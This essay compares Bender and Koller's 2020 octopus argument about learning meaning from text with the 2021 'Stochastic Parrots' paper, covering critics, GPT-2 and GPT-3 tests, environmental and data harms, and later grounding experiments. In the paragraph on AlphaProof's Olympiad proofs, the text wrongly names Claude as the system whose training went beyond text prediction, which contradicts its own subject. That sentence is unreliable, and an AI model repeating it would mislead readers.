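# The octopus argument and "Stochastic Parrots": what the two papers share and where they differ

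## The 2020 paper: why text alone is said not to teach meaning

The octopus argument and the phrase "stochastic parrot" come from two papers about language models, which are computer systems that learn to predict strings of text. The earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), concerns what a system can learn from text; NLU stands for natural language understanding. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, wrote it and presented it on 7 July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The later paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), is mainly about the costs and harms of ever larger language models. Bender wrote it with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and it came out on 1 March 2021 in the proceedings of FAccT, a conference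 on fairness, accountability and transparency. The byline gives Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), she altered her name after Google told the authors it employed to take their names off the paper.

Bender and Koller were reacting to how researchers and journalists wrote about two models of the time, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. BERT's developers, for instance, wrote of training "a model that understands sentence relationships". Bender and Koller thought such wording confused words with what they are for, two things that competent speakers rarely perceive separately. They argued that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn ...". The paper won the conference's Best Theme Paper award.

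### Form, intent and conventional meaning

In the 2020 paper, form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, such as informing someone, getting them to act or just being sociable. Intents are about something outside language, which is often the physical world the speakers share but can also be something abstract, such as a bank account or a file system.

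Bender and Koller then define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. E × I contains every possible pairing of an expression with an intent, and M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an utterance means recovering i from e.

A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays constant across every context of use. When a dinner guest says, "It's cold in here," the conventional meaning is that the temperature is low where the speaker is. The guest may want the host to close a window, while someone who says the same words when viewing a house for sale may be haggling over the price. The host works out s from knowledge of English, then uses the open window, the guest's bare arms and a guess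 at the guest's state of mind to infer the intent i. The listener therefore reaches M through C, but has to infer much of the intent.

Both relations connect text to something outside it. One must be able to check a conventional meaning for truth against some model of the world, and the guest's intent concerns an actual window. A learner that receives only text sees expressions without the meanings or intents that go with them. Bender and Koller hold that it cannot work these out from the expressions alone, however many it studies.

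### The octopus

In the paper's famous thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict how B will answer A. O then grows lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Whether A notices the switch depends on what A brings up.

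The islanders mostly swap trivial notes about their days, and in these exchanges O can pass as one of them. The notes serve a social purpose, so a reply only has to fit what came before. Fluent chat is weak evidence of understanding because a learner could produce it from form alone.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed building instructions and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it has observed those words in much the same contexts as "mango" and "nail". It has also observed that B often answered messages about such things with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies all of the reply's meaning.

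Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. A useful answer has to connect the words to the actual sticks and bear, so a stock phrase won't do. O would be found out at this point, "if A hadn't been eaten by the bear before noticing the deception".

Bender and Koller write that O's replies seem meaningful because "A can make sense of them", not because they make sense in themselves. English sentences normally come from people who intend something, so A assumes that this sender does too. She combines the conventional meaning of the words with what she knows of B, and infers an intent that nobody had. People also read intent into the replies of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, and grew attached to it even when they knew what it was. If Bender and Koller are right, a reader's impression that a text is meaningful is evidence about the reader.

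Bender and Koller's argument differs from John Searle's Chinese Room, with which readers often confuse it. Searle (1980) imagined someone who follows rulebooks so well that the answers are indistinguishable from a Chinese speaker's, and argued that there would still be no understanding. Bender and Koller doubt that a learner restricted to form could answer that well, and expect it to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" sooner or later.

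Julian Michael, who analysed the debate in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reads the octopus story as an illustration, not a diagnostic test. He quotes Bender from the conference chat saying that its purpose was "to show what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input". In the same chat, Koller agreed with a more empirical reading, on which unrestricted conversation would eventually expose the learner. Even this is a modest claim, because it is only that the system will fail some unspecified test, so no single success can refute it.

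The story has a weakness that its authors partly acknowledge. Surviving the bear takes "reasoning and creative thinking" as well as a link between words and things, so if O failed, we couldn't tell which of these it lacked. Many people who know what a bear is would have no useful advice to telegraph. The setting also subtly makes the story more persuasive, because O has heard two people's small talk, whereas a model trained on the web has read a great deal about bears.

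### Java and photographs

Two narrower thought experiments avoid most of these troubles, and the argument rests more securely on them than on the octopus.

In one thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a language model of any design, trained for any length of time on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model gets only the program text, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs. They then ask it to run a program and give the result. The meaning of a Java program is easy to state because it is the function from the program's inputs to its outputs, and there is no speaker's state of mind to guess at.

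The other experiment uses English text and a very large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. The model learns to predict the text and can be trained on any task using the images. It must then answer a question about a picture, such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?"

The authors call both tests ridiculous and "patently unfair", and the unfairness is their point. In the slides of their talk, preserved in the University of Washington's *Neural language models* course deck, the reply to the objection "That's not fair!" is "Of course not!" The tests are unfair because the training data lack something the task requires, the relation between the forms and what they are about. The results don't depend on inventiveness under pressure or on a charitable listener, since an answer such as "three dogs" is either right or wrong.

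The photo test seems the harder of the two to rebut, because nothing in a sentence about dogs indicates which part of an image shows a dog. However, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that a text model's internal representations of words map onto those of vision models, and treats this as a sign that grounding does not need sensory training.

The Java test has an obvious flaw, because real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which check that a function returns a given output for a given input. Colleagues pointed this out, and Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java this way. They counted unit tests as partial grounding, and added that the learner's developer would have to equip it to identify and interpret them. They do not argue for that condition, and it is doubtful. If a line of code asserts that `add(2, 2)` equals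 4, a system trained to predict the next symbol will predict better if it works out the sum, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is. The same holds wherever people write a question and its answer together, as they often do. Ordinary text therefore contains more information about the outside world than the thought experiment allows for, although how much more will vary with the subject.

Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. In one study they cite, Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In another, English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a live speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio. Learning seems to depend on joint attention, in which child and caregiver attend to the same thing and both know it. Toddlers whose caregivers name what the child is already looking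 at have larger vocabularies. Bender and Koller conclude that since children do not learn meaning from form alone, "we should not expect machines to do so either".

This is good evidence about children but weak evidence about machines. The Mandarin study concerned sounds, which are form. Infants failed to learn them from passive exposure, yet Bender and Koller agree that language models do learn form that way. Infants and models evidently learn differently, so what infants need is a poor guide to what models need.

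### What the argument leaves out

Bender and Koller set limits on their claim that later discussion often omits. It covers only language models in a strict sense, systems "trained only on the task of string prediction". For these systems the amount of text makes no difference, however long the octopus listens. He could not simply memorise enough replies, they argue, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world and he would have to store infinitely many pairs of message and response. This argument rules out a lookup table but not a learner that generalises. For that case they fall back on the point that the missing relation was never in the data.

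Outside the class, they allow a good deal:

- A system that also trains on labelled semantic data is exempt. Reading comprehension sets, or pairs of sentences marked "entailed", specify relations that go beyond form, and a sufficiently sophisticated network "might learn some aspects of meaning" from them.
- Text paired with grounding is exempt too. Their examples include photographs, eye-gaze records and dialogues annotated for whether the speakers succeeded. A system could learn meaning to the extent that such data represent communicative intent.
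- Cues such as "tl;dr", which prompt a model to summarise, are a borderline case. One may hold that the cue adds a signal beyond pure form, or that the model finds summaries without understanding the text.
- Large language models may well turn out to be important components of a full solution.

These exemptions matter more now than in 2020 because developers have since added post-training (further training on things like human ratings, worked examples and automatically checked answers), and many models also take in images. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) observes that the most capable models no longer train on text alone. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) warned that the argument supports no strong prediction about systems trained mainly, but not exclusively, on text prediction. In *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), Ohmer, Bruno and Hupkes list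 several authors who hold that the training signal of at least some models goes beyond form. Bender and Koller say only that such systems might learn some meaning, and leave it to evidence whether a given one has.

Some machine translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. The paper concedes that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, that would seem to contradict its conclusion. It then suggests that perhaps accurate translation does not require understanding. This reply is consistent, but anyone free to repeat it after each success can keep the thesis whatever the systems go on to do. The thesis then becomes one about the definition of meaning, and critics have attacked that definition.

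### Manning's objection

Christopher Manning, a professor of linguistics and computer science at Stanford, rejects the idea that meaning must be a link to the world. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022), he names Bender and Koller in an endnote as holding that view. He argues that meaning comes in degrees and is the network of connections between a word and other things, "whether they be objects in the world or other linguistic forms".

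Manning's example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has a reasonable idea of what the word means, and hearing one played makes that idea richer. Someone who has never encountered a shehnai but is told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe also has some of the meaning. So does someone who has only read a novel in which shehnai players sit at the entrance to a house before a wedding. That reader may know something about the instrument's cultural place that the person who held one doesn't. He concludes that on this definition "there can be no doubt that pretrained language models learn meanings", though these meanings are often very incomplete and call for sensory data as well.

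Weil's profile of Bender presents Manning as believing that language need not refer to anything outside itself. His essay is more moderate, since it counts connections between words and objects in the world as part of meaning. But he told Weil that the reference view was "a narrow position", and when she asked him to define meaning, he replied, "Honestly, I think that's difficult."

Bender and Koller had answered this kind of objection two years before Manning's essay. They wrote that they had made their definition of meaning as general as they could while keeping the one crucial point, a link between form and something outside language. Relations among forms, such as the grammatical structure of sentences or the similarity of words, may well be learnable from text, but calling those relations meaning would ignore that people use language to convey intents. They accept that models pick up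 "a potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection" of meaning.

The two sides differ less about what models learn from text than about whether to call it meaning. Both agree that models learn something from text and that text leaves something out. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* calls the 2020 proof "straightforward and convincing under some (but not all) mainstream definitions" of meaning, which seems right.

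The shehnai example does not settle whether a network made only of words carries any meaning. The person who hears "like an oboe" already knows oboes, or at least pipes and music, from experience, and so can connect the new word to words already tied to the world. The octopus has no such words. Bender and Koller can accept everything about the shehnai, and in effect they do in their slides, where they say that people who have learned a language can use it without sharing a situation. Manning needs the further claim that the network of words carries some meaning, which his definition grants but the example does not show. A later formal result falls between the two positions. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, which like Bender and Koller puts intended meaning first, proves that systems trained on form without context learn impoverished representations of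 that meaning, which is a weaker claim than that they learn none.

### GPT-2, bears and sums

In two appendices, Bender and Koller use GPT-2 in place of the octopus. The appendices are now dated, but they contain the paper's most testable claim.

For the bear scenario, they gave GPT-2 a prompt in which a character named Robinson, who has only sticks, cries for help and a survivalist begins to answer. They printed the first five random completions. One advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, another recommended placing the sticks over one's head, and a third turned into a news story about a grizzly's release into the woods. The authors thought that GPT-2 had learned which words tend to appear with bears and sticks, but failed because it did not know what the prompt meant.

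For arithmetic, the prompt was "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other continued as fiction without answering the sum. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond the current capability of GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

That prediction failed almost at once. In May 2020, before the conference met, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3, a larger model that had likewise trained only on text prediction. The researchers gave it a few worked examples in the prompt and then tested it on 2,000 problems of each kind. It got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit ones and about 25% of four-digit ones. To check whether it had memorized the answers, they searched the training data for the three-digit addition problems and found only 17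 of the 2,000. Its mistakes included failing to carry a one, which looks more like faulty calculation than faulty recall. The worked examples were themselves text, and the model's ability to use them came from predicting text, which counts against the possible defence that they added a signal beyond form, as with "tl;dr". The blogger Gwern Branwen also ran the octopus paper's arithmetic prompts on GPT-3, and Michael reports that it answered them correctly.

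After some coaxing, Branwen got reasonable-sounding advice about the bear from GPT-3. Michael is unimpressed, because the story was about the ability to improvise and GPT-3 roughly repeated what the National Park Service recommends. But he criticizes the original experiment more strongly. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, so a sample from it shows what might plausibly follow a phrase on the web, which need not be true or helpful. The arithmetic completion that turned into fiction fits this explanation well. A bad continuation therefore shows little about what the model could do with the right prompt.

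Current models do such sums easily and give sensible advice about bears. They are poor evidence for or against the 2020 thesis, because post-training puts most of them outside its scope. The thesis does cover GPT-3, whose results count against the paper's forecast about arithmetic but don't affect its definition of meaning. Text is well suited to teaching sums, because people write the question and the answer on the same line.

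### Advice to researchers

The "climbing" in the title refers to a worry about progress. Viewed from the bottom up, a field does well when it keeps solving the problems it sets itself, as language technology was doing rapidly. The top-down question is whether researchers are climbing the right hill. Bender and Koller point out that earlier generations, who used grammars and then statistics, also felt they were advancing steadily until the limits of their methods became clear.

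Bender and Koller recommend humility towards language and caution about artificial tasks. Crowd workers who write questions for a reading test aren't trying to learn the answers, so the test may not resemble real use. Bender and Koller also want researchers to value the slow work of building better tasks, and to try a model on many of them, because conventional meaning doesn't change from task to task. Finally, they recommend examining successes as closely as errors. BERT, for example, scored well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance once other researchers added examples that stopped certain words from giving away the answers.

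Bender and Koller say that if a system beats the rate at which human annotators agree with one another, the task probably contains statistical artefacts. That rule of thumb was reasonable in 2020 but is less convincing now, because as a standing rule it would turn every strong result into a reason to doubt the test. Michael warns that someone who always reasons this way is closed to all evidence. In their slides, Bender and Koller also give positive advice that avoids this problem. They ask for tasks and datasets that tie language to reality or to interaction, so that models trained on them "don't have to learn from form alone".

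## The 2021 paper: what it takes from the octopus argument and what it adds

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asks in its subtitle whether language models can be too big. BERT had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in 2019, and Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion by early 2021. Over the same period, the training text grew from 16 to 745 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to weigh the drawbacks before building the next model. Their paper is a survey that argues a position, with no new data or experiments. It discusses meaning only after long sections on energy and training data.

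A dispute at Google made the paper famous three months before it came out. Google asked Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw it, and on 2 December 2020 she announced that the company had forced her out (MIT Technology Review, *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, 2020). Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" (Fortune, 2020). Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

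### Energy, money and data

Bender and colleagues write that environmental impact should be considered first for models as large as the newest ones. Their main figures come from a 2019 study by Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. The 284 tonnes include an automated search through possible designs for the model, and a single training run emits far less. Strubell's team estimated that training the base version of BERT used about as much energy as a flight across America. They also found that a gain of 0.1 in BLEU, a score for translation quality, could cost $150,000 in computing, so many universities cannot afford such research.

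Dean objected to this part in particular. In the email to staff, which Dice (2020) quotes, he complained that the authors had "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies". The published version does discuss compressed models and tools for measuring energy use, but its emissions figures come from one study, so the objection has some force. It has less force against the authors' point about who bears the environmental harm, because more efficient training would reduce that harm without changing who bears it. They ask whether people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 affected by floods in Sudan, should bear the harm from ever larger English models when nobody is building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

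Bender and colleagues argue that a huge collection of web text can still be narrow. GPT-2's developers gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger crawl of the web by keeping the pages that most resembled GPT-2's collection. Another dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, excludes every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues inferred that this would also remove pages written by and for LGBTQ people, and Bender's 2022 slides cite a later study of the same dataset in support.

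Old text also reflects old attitudes. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people and revised articles about earlier ones. A model trained before these changes would keep the older framing, a problem that "Stochastic Parrots" calls "value-lock".

"Stochastic Parrots" recommends that developers collect only as much data as they can afford to document. Otherwise they build up "documentation debt", meaning datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Testing the finished model is a poor substitute for documentation, because testers have to know beforehand which groups to check for, and automatic toxicity detectors tend to give higher scores to sentences that just mention a marginalised group.

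### Form without meaning

"Stochastic Parrots" cites the 2020 paper twice in its introduction, to argue that researchers should put the successes of language models in context, and to say that these models succeed only at tasks that a system can approach by manipulating form.

"Stochastic Parrots" also takes its definition of a language model from the octopus paper, with a small change. Bender and Koller confined their argument to systems trained *only* on string prediction. The 2021 definition covers systems "trained on string prediction tasks", without the "only", so it can include models that developers train further on other data.

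"Stochastic Parrots" relies on the argument mainly in section 5, on misdirected research. BERT had set records on tests of language understanding, and about 26% of papers sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited it. The paper argues that this enthusiasm led researchers to spend less time on methods that capture meaning and on methods that work with small, carefully chosen datasets in more languages.

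Bender and colleagues write that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models take these tests, and they give two reasons. Scores fall when testers remove accidental cues, as happened with BERT on argument comprehension, and the training data contain form without meaning. Neither reason supports a claim this strong. The altered tests show that models exploited cues in those particular tests. The argument about form does not apply to systems that also learn from labelled data, and researchers commonly trained BERT on such data before testing it.

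### The reader's part

In Section 6.1, Bender and colleagues take up the role played by the islander in the octopus story, who supplies the meaning of O's replies, though they don't cite the 2020 paper. They argue that people in conversation rely on what they both know and on a rough model of each other's state of mind. Readers likewise form a partial picture of whoever wrote a text, even a stranger, and use it to interpret the words. Readers do the same with text from a language model, so its coherence is "in the eye of the beholder" and the meaning they find in it is an illusion.

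The octopus deceives one islander in private, whereas "Stochastic Parrots" considers anyone who comes across generated text, and how their interpretation of it can affect other people. As an example, it reprints GPT-3's answer to a question about the leader of Russia's Wagner group. The answer gives him a career with dates and postings, in the style of an encyclopaedia, and a reader cannot tell from the wording whether any of it is true.

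"Stochastic Parrots" adds that text generated by a language model has no communicative intent, "model of the world" or model of the reader's mind behind it. This goes further than the 2020 paper because it is a claim about what a network contains, and "Stochastic Parrots" infers it from the training data without examining a network. The paper's account of readers doesn't depend on this claim, since people would interpret the text in the same way whether or not the claim is true.

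Bender and colleagues end this passage by describing a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means random but following a probability distribution, so a stochastic parrot need not repeat anything word for word. In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender said that the verb "to parrot" was a better source for the metaphor than the bird, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind.

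The parrot comparison was not new. The philosopher Regina Rini had earlier written of a "statistical parrot", and in September 2020 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote of "randomized parrots" in an email to Bender and Koller. The 2021 paper grew out of Twitter messages between Bender and Gebru. According to Bender's 2022 slides, seven people pooled their knowledge to finish it by a 7 October deadline. Google did not let three of them put their names on it.

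The authors were warning about a use of language models that was still rare, and Bender recalled in the 2025 interview that they felt they were on "thin ice" with this part. In late 2020 most language models were components of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for example, a model helped choose between possible wordings, while the content came from the person speaking. In later slides, Bender describes the change since then as a move from asking which string is more plausible to asking what word comes next.

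### What each harm depends on

Most of the harms that "Stochastic Parrots" catalogues don't depend on its argument about meaning, so rejecting the argument isn't a reason to dismiss them.

A model that understood every word would still use electricity, and training it on the same unrepresentative, undocumented text would cause the same problems. When a language model is part of a system that classifies people, its biases can affect decisions about them even if nobody reads any generated text, and neither they nor the system's users are likely to notice. Bender and colleagues also warn that attackers can get a model to output personal information from its training data, which is easier with larger models, and that this risk "doesn't hinge on seeming coherence of synthetic text". Better understanding might make it easier to train a model to withhold this information, but the model would still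 contain it.

Critics still object to AI's energy use. Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, presents Gebru's case that AI data centres do devastating environmental damage and aren't really necessary. Gebru co-wrote the 2021 paper, so her case doesn't independently confirm its claims. The paper also remarks that running a model may in the long run use far more energy than training it, a point that now matters more than its training figures. As Bender pointed out in the 2025 interview, Google now adds a generated overview to search results without being asked, so models run even for people who never chose to use one. The 2019 estimates don't include the energy this uses.

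Other harms occur only when a reader takes generated text for something a person wrote. Researchers studying extremism had shown that GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist. Bender and colleagues feared that extremist recruiters would use it to fill message boards cheaply, so that newcomers would believe many people there shared their views. A model that understood its readers better would, if anything, be more dangerous in this case.

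The best example in "Stochastic Parrots" is a translation error. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post in which he had written "good morning" in Arabic. Machine translation had rendered it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. Unlike the octopus's messages, the translation started from something a person meant, a greeting. The danger was that someone who couldn't read the Arabic would assume the translation said what he meant.

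The error led to an arrest because someone acted on it as though it were what the man had said. The system's lack of understanding may not be to blame, since Bender and Koller had suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. If so, a better system would have translated the greeting correctly without understanding it. Human translators, who do understand, also make mistakes. Bender and colleagues add that fluency makes such errors harder to spot, especially in longer passages, where awkward wording might otherwise have alerted the reader.

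A human translator can also be held accountable. "Stochastic Parrots" connects the risks of generated text to its entering conversations "without any person or entity being accountable for it". Understanding would not fix this, because a company could accept or refuse liability for a system whether or not the system understands anything. Bender and colleagues blur the point in a footnote on systems that steer a model's output towards a chosen topic or style. They suggest distinguishing such steering from communicative intent by asking whether the system or its operator is accountable for the truth of the output. By that test, the writer of an anonymous letter would seem to have no communicative intent. The warning about accountability is stronger without the footnote, because it then concerns institutions and does not depend on a theory of meaning.

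Far more people are now exposed to these harms. In the 2025 interview Bender said that companies encourage people to use text generators as sources of information, and that many do. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, calls inferring intelligence from fluent language "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". Both co-wrote the 2021 paper, and their remarks do not measure how often readers are misled. If the systems were more accurate, people would be wrong to trust them less often, but they would probably also check less, and still nobody would be answerable for the remaining errors.

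Of the 2021 paper's criticisms, only the charge of misdirected research depends on the claim that models do not understand language, and only in part. Bender and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of the world's languages, used by more than a billion people, have little or no support from language technology. If the race to build larger models drew effort away from those languages, that was harmful whether or not the models understand language.

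The 2021 paper also argues that work on large language models might bring the field no closer to machines that understand language. The record since then makes this harder to defend. Developers did add other kinds of data, much as Bender and Koller had wanted, but they built on large language models instead of abandoning them. That fits Bender and Koller's remark that such models might become components of a full solution better than it fits the "garden path" in the title of the 2021 paper's section 5. A defender of the 2021 paper can reply that another route would have been quicker or cheaper, though nobody can test that.

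### What the authors asked for, and what they left out

Most of the recommendations address harms that do not depend on the argument about meaning. Bender and colleagues ask researchers to consider energy and money before starting a project, to report efficiency as well as accuracy, and to choose training data deliberately. They recommend "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines its project has failed and works out why. They also want developers to consult the people a system will affect, including those who will never use it.

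Larger language models have improved speech recognition, which gives Deaf and hard-of-hearing people better automatic captions. Bender and colleagues take seriously the objection that holding back on these models, as they advise, might deprive people who are already badly served. They answer that the largest models are usually too slow for live captioning and that there may be other ways to improve it. They suggest treating large models, if these prove necessary, as a technology with both good and harmful uses, perhaps by putting a detectable watermark in generated text or through regulation.

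"Stochastic Parrots" uses its strongest wording in the conclusion, where it calls work on "synthetic human behavior" a "bright line in ethical AI development". A bright line usually means a limit nobody may cross, but in the same sentence the paper asks only that developers understand and model the effects to prevent foreseeable harm. This reads as a demand for caution before imitating people rather than a ban. The demand had little visible effect at first. In her 2022 slides, Bender answered "No" to whether development had slowed down and "Yes, but…" to whether documentation had become more common.

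Bender has since said that the paper left out labour practices, meaning the treatment of the people who prepare the data, and the use of other people's creative work. She said this in an IEEE Spectrum interview of 30 June 2026, which AInauten News' *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* (2026) summarises. In the 2025 interview she had already described how writing and art stop being individual people's work once a company mixes them into a dataset, which it then treats as its own. This harm, too, would remain if models understood everything they read. The labour issue also complicates the paper's main remedy, because people have to be paid to curate and document data carefully.

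## Where the two papers part, and what the evidence shows

The two papers share an author and some reasoning about form, but they ask different questions.

| | 2020 paper | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a system learn meaning from text alone? | Can language models be too big? |
| Kind of claim | An argument in principle, with thought experiments | A survey of costs and harms, with recommendations |
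| Role of model size | Irrelevant | The subject |
| Audience | Researchers in language technology | Researchers and developers, at a conference on fairness and accountability |
| Remedy | Tasks and data that tie language to the world | Budgeting for costs, documenting data, consulting the people affected |

According to the 2020 paper, no amount of text can supply the missing link between words and things. Better results from larger models therefore don't refute that principle, though they did prove the paper's prediction about arithmetic wrong. These results make part of the 2021 paper's warning more urgent, because readers more easily mistake a larger model's writing for a person's.

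### Which systems the claims cover

The papers disagree about models such as BERT once researchers have trained them further on labelled data. In 2020, Bender and Koller wrote of this further training, "Our arguments do not apply to such scenarios." In 2021, Bender and colleagues included these uses when they wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place". Their definition of a language model also covered models retrained for tasks like summarisation.

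The evidence for that verdict comes from tests with altered data. In one test that Bender and Koller describe, a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's answers depended heavily on how much the two sentences overlapped. Overlap is a poor guide, since "the nurse thanked the doctor" does not follow from "the doctor thanked the nurse". On pairs that researchers wrote to defeat this shortcut, BERT scored significantly below chance, so it had learned a wrong rule and applied it consistently.

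Bender and Koller took such results as a reason for caution about systems they had exempted. Whether a particular system with further training understands anything is a separate question. To answer it, researchers need to run altered tests on many tasks and study how the system reaches its answers.

In May 2026 Bender conceded that models trained on both images and text, as many now are, may meet the 2020 paper's definition of meaning, though only in an "extremely thin" way. The exemptions in that paper already pointed to this. A captioned photograph links some words to something outside language, but it records little of what a speaker wanted to achieve by using them. The link is presumably stronger for "dog" than for "promise".

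The success of such systems in mathematics, for example, bears differently on the two papers. *Understanding Large Language Models*, an overview from July 2026, reports that language models have reached silver-medal standard in formal reasoning on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof of 2024, combines a language model with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

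Bender and colleagues attributed the apparent coherence of generated text to readers, who find sense in whatever they read. A proof checker such as Lean doesn't read meaning into a proof, and a system "haphazardly stitching together" forms would have almost no chance of getting proofs of Olympiad problems past it. A defender of the phrase "stochastic parrot" can answer that Lean judges a proof on its form alone, so passing it is the kind of success the 2021 paper allowed for. That answer is consistent with "without any reference to meaning" but not with "haphazardly". The proofs don't test the strict 2020 argument either way, because Claude's training went well beyond predicting text.

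### Whether text alone can lead to the world

Anders Søgaard, a professor of computer science and philosophy at the University of Copenhagen, has argued for years that the octopus could do better than its inventors claim. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), he distinguishes inferential meaning, which consists of relations among words, from referential meaning, which links words to things. He asks whether language models have each kind, and asks the same about chatbots trained on feedback, which gives sixteen possible positions. He finds that people defend only five of them, and he argues for a sixth.

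Many critics of the octopus argument accept that text can teach only the inferential kind. Søgaard thinks it can probably teach reference too. In a keynote abstract for LUHME, a workshop on language understanding, he suggests that similarity of structure may be enough for grounding.

His example is a radio tuned to a talk station and fitted with a one-pixel camera. From the talk, the radio learns which colour words occur in similar contexts and arranges them accordingly, with "violet" closer to "purple" than to "yellow". The camera provides a second arrangement, of the colours themselves. If the two arrangements have the same shape, and that shape has no symmetries, they can be matched in only one way. The match pairs each word with its colour, even though nobody has named a colour while showing it to the camera.

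Søgaard tried something similar with BERT and ResNet152, an image-recognition network. Both represent an item as a vector, or list of numbers. From a few matched pairs of images and words, Søgaard computed a linear mapping that brings the image vectors as close as possible to the vectors for the matching words. He then applied the mapping to new images and looked up the nearest words among 79,059 candidates. The right word was among the nearest hundred in 68% of cases, compared with about 0.13% by chance. Larger language models did better.

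This result is striking, but the experiment did not meet the conditions of the 2020 photo test, which allowed no connection between the text and the pictures. Søgaard's mapping began with matched pairs, and ResNet152 had learned from photographs that people had sorted into named categories, so human concepts had already shaped its vectors. A fair trial would use an image network trained without labels and match the two sets of vectors without any pairs. Søgaard expects that to work, because programs can already align the vocabularies of two languages this way.

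A variation on the octopus story in *To Dissect an Octopus* shows more clearly how much the pairs matter. From text alone, the octopus works out where every colour word lies between light and dark, between warm and cool, and so on, without knowing what any of these words refer to. He then comes ashore, and A shows him what light, warm and saturated colours look like. Now he can pick out lavender, which nobody has shown him. Michael writes that the octopus learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

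In the 2020 conference chat, Bender granted that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle use the structure of language "to get a long ways". The strict thesis, that meaning can't be learned from form alone, still holds if a learner needs any toehold at all. But if a handful of examples is enough, the learner can get nearly everything else from text, and the thesis matters much less in practice. Nobody has established how small the toehold can be for a whole vocabulary. Colour words are an easy case because their relations are largely geometric.

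Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT ran an experiment close to the Java test in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024). They trained a small language model on about a million random puzzles in Karel, a teaching language whose commands move a robot around a grid. Its only training task was to predict the next symbol. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote solved the puzzle.

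Jin and Rinard then trained a probe, a small separate network, to recover the robot's situation partway through a program from the language model's internal numbers. The probe succeeded even though the model's training text never contained these intermediate situations, and it improved at about the same stage of training as the model's programs did. But the probe might have been following the commands itself. To check, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant and trained new probes to recover the robot's situation under the changed rules. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the model's internal numbers already reflected the original rules.

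The training text did include input-output examples, in the form of several pairs of grids before each program that showed the robot's world before and after the program ran. Bender and Koller exclude such examples from their Java test and count them as partial grounding, so the experiment does not refute them. But it does undercut their condition that a developer must equip the learner to identify and interpret unit tests. Jin and Rinard's model received the grids as ordinary symbols, in the same stream as the commands, and learned to use them by predicting what came next.

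Leaving out the grids would bring the experiment closer to the Java test, but random programs on their own contain almost nothing to learn. Researchers would need programs people wrote for a purpose, with every test and worked example removed. A critic could still object, correctly, that a programmer's choice of commands reveals what the commands do, but the same is true of the choice of words in most of what people write.

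### "Any model of the world"

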